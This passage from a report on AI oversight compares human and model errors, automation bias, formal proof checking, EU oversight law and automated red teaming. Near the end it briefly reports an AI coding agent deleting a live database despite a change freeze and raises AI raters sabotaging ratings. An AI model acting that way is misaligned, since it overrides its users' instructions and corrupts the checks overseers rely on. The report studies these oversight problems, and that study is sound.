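This exploratory analysis is based on argument and doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions is. Human ratings are also vulnerable to five of the six conditions. The exception is collusion between AI systems, which can't corrupt ratings that come only from people. But people can't reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities.

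## Whether people make different mistakes, alone and with AI help

AI models often fail on the same cases, so an unaided person is more useful as a second check the less their errors overlap with a model's. In most direct comparisons, people's errors overlap with a model's less than two models' errors overlap with each other, but more than expected by chance. The overlap grows when people see the AI's answer before giving their own.

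### The same items for people and models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 items from eight datasets to both people and AI models. Many of the items resemble real oversight work, such as judging whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 participants were online workers. For each item, Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from three participants working without AI assistance, and the most common of five answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

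People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often not on the same ones. Shi and colleagues define two measures of the difference:

- The *opportunity* is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. Here it was 12.7%.
- The *risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. Here it was 15.5%.

A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it, would score 78.0% (65.3% plus the opportunity). People and Sonnet were both wrong on the other 22.0% of items. Independent errors would have coincided on about 13% of items, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 1.7.

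The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash. People were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

Some of this difference comes from people being more cautious than Sonnet. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. A prompt telling Sonnet to be more cautious might have prevented some of the mistakes that people corrected. Other corrections may come from the format of the test. The cultural-knowledge questions allowed several true answers but usually had only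 one, and people corrected Sonnet 96 times when it had marked more than one. People could have made some of those corrections just by expecting a single right answer.

Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary work. A model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for people to correct. The "unassisted" people may also have had help. The instructions for the household-robot items prohibited it, but the others that Shi and colleagues inspected did not say whether people could search the web, and nobody knows what participants did. If some asked a chatbot, truly unaided people would probably overlap less with the models than these figures suggest.

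### Fake photographs

The overlap was smaller still when people and models tried to spot fake photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (*Can You Trust What You See?*, 2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. Six image generators each made a fake version of every photograph. A group of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each, and four AI models judged all 1,400. The models tended to be right about the same images as each other, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. The correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.34.

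The models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 44% of the fakes. People detected 65% of the fakes but wrongly labelled 36% of the real photographs as fake. The models and people also gave different reasons for their answers. For example, all four models labelled a fake photograph of burnt toast on a plate with fresh tomatoes as real, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited its natural textures and lighting. One participant labelled it as fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

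On 18.8% of the images, people were right and most of the models were wrong. The reverse happened on 10.4%, and on 15.2% both were wrong. These figures overstate people's ability, because six sevenths of the images were fake and people were more inclined to call an image fake. If only 50 of 1,000 images were fake, people with the same error rates would flag about 33 of the fakes and about 340 real images.

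Low correlation can also come from guessing. A coin flip catches half of all fakes, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. People caught 48.5% of the images from the hardest generator, and the models caught 5.9%. People did only slightly better than a coin there, since they called real photographs fake 36% of the time rather than 50%. Each image also had fewer than two human judgments on average, so one person's luck can decide whether "people" got an image right, which lowers the measured correlation.

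### Where human and AI errors coincide

The strongest contrary evidence comes from forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with forecasts by GPT-5 models. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and data series, but only 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

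Part of the 0.963 probably comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters each give an event a 10% chance, for unrelated reasons, and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points, so their errors match. The mean squared errors are also oddly high, at 0.51 for the human forecasts and 0.45 for the AI's, when always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would give 0.25. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models reason alike.

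Byun and Wilder also prove why overlap matters when nobody knows how good a second source is. Suppose a person has an estimate of some quantity and could adjust it towards an AI's. If the person knew exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, any new information from the AI would help. Under uncertainty, and in a model with normally distributed errors, an adjustment is sure to help only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error)

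Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any AI known to be at least somewhat informative will help. A person whose estimates contain little error can tolerate almost no overlap between their errors and the AI's. The same mathematics applies when an organisation with a strong AI considers averaging in human estimates of unknown quality.

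In medicine, the evidence is mixed. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 breast cancers from Australia's screening programme. Two radiologists had judged each woman's previous mammogram normal. Experts who re-examined those mammograms judged that about a quarter showed a visible cancer that the radiologists had missed. Two AI models found 83.0% and 79.8% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the other cancers. Both models' miss rates were about 1.6 times as high for the cancers that radiologists had missed.

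The four-fifths figure may be too optimistic, although an AI that found that share of what two radiologists missed would still be a very useful third reader. The better model also found about 89% of the cancers that the experts couldn't see on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight. This is hard to explain unless the models were reading the later mammograms, on which radiologists had found the cancers. The comparison also measures how much AI finds that people missed, whereas a human-only check needs people to find what the AI missed.

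Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. They argue that how much the errors overlap depends on the task, the patients and the version of the model, so each hospital should measure the overlap on its own cases. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5%, the model errs in 7.5%, and both err in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, so they err together 2.1 times as often as expected by chance.

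Such an audit needs a very large sample, because independent errors would coincide in only about seven of those 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians fail together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval for this ratio includes 1.2. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the ratio is below 1.2, and an audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance.

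### How AI help changes people's errors

Long before language models, researchers who studied pilots and other operators described two ways in which people fail as a check on machines. They are automation bias, in which the operator follows the machine's recommendation too readily, and complacency, in which a busy operator stops monitoring the machine closely. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Shi and colleagues, this loss of vigilance is worst when the operator trusts the machine most. Complacency can occur even when the machine makes no recommendation. For example, an engineer who has read a hundred clean changes may skim the next one.

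Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help that could cause automation bias. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without showing which was Sonnet's top choice. In the other, Gemini split the item into smaller questions, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the other questions to the person.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed. It went from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of people who saw its suggestions was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. With Gemini's method, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2%. On the items the models got right, accuracy was 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points higher with help. For Sonnet, these percentages work out as follows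 per 1,000 items:

| Outcome | People without help | People who saw Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only people right | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

The suggestions reduced corrections by more than two fifths, and the coincident-failure ratio rose from about 1.7 to 2.1. A manager who looked only at people's overall accuracy would have seen a drop of less than one point.

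Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and disclosed the tips in its report to its manager. All three unassisted people chose the correct label, "not deceptive". All three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose "deceptive", even though the correct answer was on their screens. They were also less confident than the unassisted people.

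These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran a separate study for each kind of help, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a less skilled group would probably have done worse on all the items. The assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as people who defer to a model would. On two datasets, the models could also search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so some of the help was worse than the answers used for comparison.

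A randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, even though they had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training.

### When checking adds only confidence

People who see an AI's answer can still investigate it, but they may not keep an open mind. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

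Recchia and colleagues found that on the general-knowledge questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, and worse the longer they talked. They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never detects a mistake by the model. But it offers no protection against the model's mistakes once the model knows more than the person about everything. The pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories.

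They then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer and an explanation, spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

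GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, while participants ended up right on 73% with its research suggestions and 74% without them. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their research. Many took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done in the same 20 minutes without seeing it.

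### Choosing between a human and an AI answer

If people and an AI answer separately, somebody has to decide which answer to use when the answers differ. Shi and colleagues tried rules based on how confident each side was, in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average outcome was 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources.

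These rules fail when a model is confidently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks that all three people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Because both sides were unanimous, the rule treated them as tied and chose the AI's wrong answer.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success on a single task, checking 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used people's answer for the 280 sentences on which its answers were least consistent. People were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. But under this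 rule people would never check a sentence on which the AI was confidently wrong, so it can't replace checks aimed at those errors.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the AI's answer until the person has made a judgment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record a diagnosis and plan in every case before they see the model's. If the two disagree, an independent second clinician would decide.

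The order of answering also affects the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model answered either before or after seeing the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. An organisation that wants independent opinions from a person and an AI has to hide each one's answer from the other.

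A person's recorded judgment is useful as a separate check only if it comes after they have done the work, because before that it is only a guess. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave their odds before they saw GPT-4's answer but did their research after seeing it, and the research strengthened their belief in wrong answers.

A compromise is to give people the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues found that explanations, labels and confidence scores led people to rely too much on the AI. When people saw only search results and quotations, the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. People who work this way are also not fully independent, since they may never see a source the AI missed.

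### Planting known errors

Hiding the verdict doesn't stop a bored reviewer from skimming. To check for skimming, an organisation can plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test security screeners this way, adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Such a test could show whether the Claude Code users who approved 93% of requests were paying attention. Reviewers may also stay more alert if they know there is something to find.

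The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. A good source is mistakes that got past the AI checks and were found later. If reviewers normally see the AI's verdict, some planted errors should come with a confident but wrong verdict. The difference in catch rates with and without the verdict directly measures automation bias.

A few planted errors are not enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, while catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%. A high catch rate also shows only that the reviewer is vigilant, which doesn't make their mistakes independent of the AI's. They could catch every planted error and still share the AI's blind spots, because people can only plant kinds of errors that someone has already noticed.

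### What a human-only rule protects

A human-in-the-loop rule ensures that a person has a chance to object, but the AI may already have talked them out of it. A human-only rule prevents this because the person forms their judgment without the AI.

In the figures from Shi and colleagues, when people worked without help, either the person or Sonnet was right, but not both, on 282 of every 1,000 items. The person was right in 45% of those cases, so an organisation shouldn't simply accept the person's answer. But if it investigated all 282 and settled each correctly, it would fix 127 of Sonnet's 347 errors. Among people who saw Sonnet's suggestions, there would be only 178 such cases, and settling them correctly would fix 71 errors. The process would look smoother because there would be fewer disputes, but 56 more of Sonnet's errors would get through.

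People who work unaided miss out on AI help that is often good. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of assistance raised people's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. An organisation that also wants this benefit can collect people's unaided judgments first and then show them the AI's answers. The order matters because people can't give an unaided judgment once they have seen the AI's answer.

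## How to decide which checks need a person

The evidence on overlapping errors supports having an independent check, but that check doesn't have to be a person. Ghanem treats this as the strongest objection to his case for human oversight and accepts much of it. If a program that costs a few cents to run catches the same flaws as an engineer, an organisation should run the program and give the engineer other work.

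Machines already do some of this work alone. The US defence research agency DARPA banned human help in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. According to Ghanem, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted in open-source software, as well as 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. The average cost was about $152 per task.

### What can replace a person

The easiest substitute to buy is a model from another developer. Zietsman (2026) tested how much this helps, using five short programs, each with one planted bug that broke a rule of an industry such as aviation or shipping. Four AI reviewers examined each program five times without seeing the rule. Two ran on Anthropic models, one on an OpenAI model and one on a Google model.

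One program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Of the four reviewers, only Google's Gemini caught this error, and it did so every time. Claude described the swapped figures as correct. So a model with a different background can catch an error that others miss. But another program accepted the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid, and no reviewer caught it in 20 attempts.

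Zietsman also ran automated tests that stated each rule as an example with an expected result, and these caught all five bugs. Whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were, so the experiment can't show how often a company would think of the right test. Five bugs are also a very small sample.

Fixed-rule tools are a second substitute. Static analysers check code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and fuzzers feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. Like the memory sanitiser, these tools don't share a language model's tendencies. Ghanem says their weakness is coverage. A fuzzer finds crashes but not a quiet leak of customer data, and an analyser can't determine who should be allowed to see which data. The store's refund code doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a general-purpose tool would probably pass it. A test that requests $60 twice on a $100 order would expose the bug,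 but somebody has to think of that test.

Formal verification covers more because it uses a proof that the code meets a written specification for every possible input, and a program checks that proof by fixed logical rules. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code.

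It also depends on the specification. If an engineer formalises the store's refund limit as a rule about each refund separately, the buggy code satisfies that rule and can be validly proved correct. A second model or an analyser might not help, because both would be checking the code against the wrong requirement.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics shows this gap well because mathematicians now have very reliable machine checks. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third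 day of a run. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it anyway because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Four researchers who had settled a special case that August read the full proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), adds that a physicist studied the Lean version.

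The two reasons protect against different mistakes. Lean's acceptance rules out a faulty step, which matters because an attempted proof that Aaronson blogged about in 2019 turned out to be fallacious. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis meant, so someone who knows the conjecture has to compare the two. A certificate also doesn't cover what the theorem implies. After the announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of "quantum supremacy" was dead, although the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured doesn't exist.

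A theorem is easy to misstate in a formal language such as Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because it covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

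That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one for Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement in effect requires the sum of the two primes minus the target to be zero, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as zero, and the pair 3 and 3 satisfies the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six of the proof-checking programs that Karazoupis used accepted the proof. In a check of 999,998 even numbers, the pair had the right sum for only one.

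Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the final statement means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem unprovable, but Karazoupis's example passes the same test.

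Readers can also overestimate what was checked. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Another gap is that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out an expert or an AI translating a particular theorem correctly.

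Comparing the formal statement with the intended one doesn't always require a person either. The definition of a famous conjecture is published, so a model could do much of the comparison. But the store owner may be the only one who knows what a refund rule is meant to do, and in that case the owner has to be asked.

### Deciding, answering and stopping

After allowing for all these substitutes, Ghanem leaves people three functions.

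One is authority over the specification. If the requirement itself permits the harm, checking the code against it can't reveal the flaw. The people the system is for have to decide what it should do. Ghanem's claim is about who is entitled to decide, and they may still decide badly.

Another reason to require a person is accountability. Under current rules, a named person or organisation is accountable for an AI system's risks, and the system itself can't be. Ghanem concedes that a country could change these rules. People also decide more carefully when they expect to have to justify the decision.

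The last is the power to halt the system. An attacker who has corrupted a model has also corrupted every check that runs on it, so that power must not depend on the model. A simple fixed-rule program can trigger the halt, but a person must choose its thresholds and answer for them. Having a supervisor present does little good if they learn about the system only from a dashboard that the same model writes, because the dashboard would give them no reason to stop it.

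None of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions, and only the last has much to do with independent errors. Someone can own a specification and answer for a product while using AI all day. The three functions are therefore a weak reason to require unaided work, but they remain a reason to keep people involved even if AI becomes better than people at finding mistakes.

### Who knows what people want

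Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, because there is no other standard to measure against. This holds even though AI could become more accurate than people on most other questions. They add that values change, and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

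The security researcher Bruce Schneier makes a similar distinction in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He argues that factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, should go to whoever answers them most accurately, while people should keep the questions on which values conflict, such as immigration policy. Many decisions involve both. Deciding whether to allow self-driving cars, for example, requires a factual estimate of how many people they would kill and a value judgement about whether a society should accept those deaths in exchange for fewer deaths overall.

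Jain and colleagues accept that AI could become good at predicting people's values. If a model can reliably predict how a committee would respond to a proposal, the committee has less reason to meet. People are also inconsistent. Their answers at the end of a long shift can differ from those they would give after careful thought, and a model might come closer to the considered answer than a tired person does.

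But somebody has to check the predictions against answers from people. If a model predicts people's answers correctly 95% of the time, about 460 fresh answers are enough to confirm this to within two percentage points. An organisation could collect that many carefully, giving people time to think and allowing no AI in the room. It matters a great deal that these people work unaided, for the same reason as in a human baseline.

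The sample would have to be fresh each time values or circumstances change and include the people the decision affects. So good prediction could reduce the human role to an occasional check without removing it.

Jain and colleagues give two other reasons for keeping human raters. A model that has learned to exploit the weaknesses of AI raters may not fool people in the same way, and a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. People can cheat too, but institutions have long experience guarding against it. Both reasons could weaken as AI raters become more robust and easier to inspect, but the argument from values would not.

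### Five criteria

To decide how much an AI may do alone, Ghanem uses five properties of the action:

- *Consequence*: how much harm results if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility*: whether anyone can undo the action, and how fast.
- *Time-criticality*: how long the decision can wait, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- *Verifiability*: whether there is a check that is independent of the AI taking the action. Fixed-rule tools and proofs count for most. A model counts only if its measured coincident-failure ratio with the acting AI is acceptably close to 1.
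- *Adversarial exposure*: whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or whether the action changes the AI system itself, for example its training data.

An AI may act alone when the action is harmless, quick to undo, independently checkable and out of attackers' reach, as when it removes duplicate security alerts. If an action meets all but one of these conditions, the AI may act within limits that a person sets in advance. Someone can veto its actions and later audits a sample of them. The same applies to urgent actions that are reversible or checkable. When the harm is serious or hard to undo and there is time for a review, a person approves each action. The AI only advises when no independent check exists and either the harm is serious or attackers can influence the inputs. People always decide whether to change the specification, replace a model, disable a safeguard or accept the remaining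 risk.

An organisation can change whether a check needs a person, as the refund code shows. Customers can exploit the bug on purpose, so adversarial exposure is high. If nobody has written a test that adds up refunds, verifiability is low, and a person has to decide whether to ship the code. If the store writes that test, caps each refund at a small amount and holds payments for two days so that staff can cancel them, only the adversarial exposure remains. The AI could then ship changes within set limits without a person reviewing each one.

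Ghanem lets the person accountable for the system define "high" and "low". Each organisation can therefore adapt the rule, but a hurried manager can also class a serious harm as minor. Verifiability is also easy to overstate, because someone has to measure the coincident-failure ratio again whenever either model changes.

The criteria also don't settle whether the person may use AI. When a person approves each action, Ghanem requires them to form a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. The advisory level covers the riskiest and least checkable actions, but its definition doesn't include this rule, and under it the AI's output is one input among others. A separate list of conditions for effective review does include the rule, which seems at least as important at the advisory level, since nothing else would catch the AI's mistake.

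### Six jobs in checking AI

Ghanem's examples come from software security, but the table applies the same criteria to six jobs in evaluating and controlling AI. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Job | What decides the answer | Must the person work unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | No tool can check whether the requirement is the right one | No. AI may draft, but a person states the goal first and makes the decision |
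| Labelling reference answers | One wrong label distorts every score that uses it | Yes, unless a fixed-rule program can check the answer |
| Spot-auditing AI graders | The audit is there to find errors that the graders share | Yes, and without seeing the grade |
| Reviewing a safety case | Serious harm, few independent checks, and an author who wants approval | For the first reading. AI may help with details afterwards |
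| Settling disputes between AI judges | The judges have already flagged the case as doubtful | Only if the dispute is about values. Otherwise AI may supply evidence, but no verdict |
| Authorising irreversible acts | Nobody can correct a mistake later | Presence is enough to make someone answerable. Catching errors takes an unaided judgment |

A ban on AI would make specifications worse, because models are good at listing cases that the owner forgot, such as two partial refunds on one order. But the owner may approve a fluent draft without noticing what it leaves out. If the owner first writes one sentence, such as "no customer ever gets back more than they paid", they can compare the draft with it. In this case, that comparison would have exposed the bug.

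Reference answers need the strictest rule because people measure models against them, and an answer that came from a model can hide the errors the test should find.

Spot audits should include cases on which all the AI graders agree. If 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's main test, an auditor who recognises every error would need a random sample of 32 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who misses 40% of errors would need 54. If only 1% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, the required samples rise to 299 and 498. Samples of these sizes are practical for a large evaluation. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to review, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having people approve every action, because people who approve everything stop paying attention. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

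A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer who has to trace every piece of evidence by hand may never get to the argument. It is therefore sensible for the reviewer to read the main argument without AI, write down its assumptions and the ways it could fail, and only then use AI to search the evidence. A reviewer who starts with an AI summary will mostly consider the risks that the summary mentions. The final step, deciding how much risk is acceptable, is a value judgment, so it matters more that the person making it has the authority to do so than that they work without AI.

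For factual disputes, an experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that less practised raters can be more accurate when they see an AI's evidence without its verdict than when they work unaided. On the sentences that the researchers passed to people, individual raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time where its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference too small to show that the evidence helped or harmed.

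The best way to handle irreversible acts is often to make them reversible. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. The company behind the agent responded by automatically separating test data from live data, improving its recovery tools and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect against future mistakes even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

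### What the law requires

No major legal duty of human oversight requires people to work without AI. The best-known one, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or border control. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, since a review that Ghanem cites found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training.

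The strictest rule in the article concerns remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requires presence and a form of uniqueness, since one person can't confirm twice. It doesn't require unaided work, because both people may look at the system's proposed match and confidence score. The Act's introductory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow one of the two to be the person operating the system. According to the text on another Mishcon de Reya page, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

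Independence is especially hard to achieve in this task. When a system searches millions of faces and returns the wrong person, that person usually looks very similar to the right one, so people are likely to make the same mistake. A stronger procedure would show each checker several similar faces without marking the one the system chose, and let them say that none matches.

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with Article 14. The EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards as one reason. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric identification. Future of Privacy Forum's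 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but that person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

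EU data protection authorities have advised that a token human step doesn't satisfy this rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A bank whose clerks approve whatever the score suggests may therefore break the law even though a clerk handled every application. But clerks are still allowed to read the score before looking at the application. The law requires that a person have real influence on the outcome, and a clerk who sometimes disagrees with the score can have that influence and still show automation bias.

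Commitments on nuclear weapons have less legal force. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Both are political statements, which a later government can abandon without breaking a treaty, and neither provides for outside inspection.

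The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader before the decision. But people can still use AI to help prepare those assessments. Suppose an AI writes a summary of sensor data, an officer approves it, and a president with ten minutes to decide reads it. The decision would still be under human control in the sense of the 2024 statement, but the president would know about as much as the engineer who approved the refund code.

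## Human and automated red teams

A red team for an AI system looks for security flaws as well as harmful, biased or misleading answers. A reviewer starts from code or a transcript, but a red team has to invent its own test cases, and it rarely finds a failure it didn't think to look for. If all the attackers are AIs, they may all overlook the same kinds of failure.

### The automated loop

In automated red teaming, a model does the attacking. The process runs as a loop:

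1. People choose a goal, such as finding out whether a shopping assistant will recommend a dangerous product.
2. An attacker model proposes a test.
3. The target system responds.
4. A judge, often another model, scores whether the response is a failure.
5. The attacker uses the score to propose the next test.

Shared blind spots can enter at several of these steps. If nobody lists a harm as a goal, it gets no tests. Attacker models typically vary existing prompts (*PersonaTeaming*, 2026), so their tests can stay close to ideas people already had. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI for online shopping. One warned that AI-written tests can "converge upon averages".

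The judge's mistakes can do the most damage, because the attacker learns from them. If the judge marks a harmful answer as safe, the attacker treats a successful attack as a failure and tries something else. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses an AI judge for some goals and automatic detectors for others. It acknowledges that human evaluation would have been preferable, but for some goals only a specialist can tell whether a response is really harmful.

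### People and agents on one network

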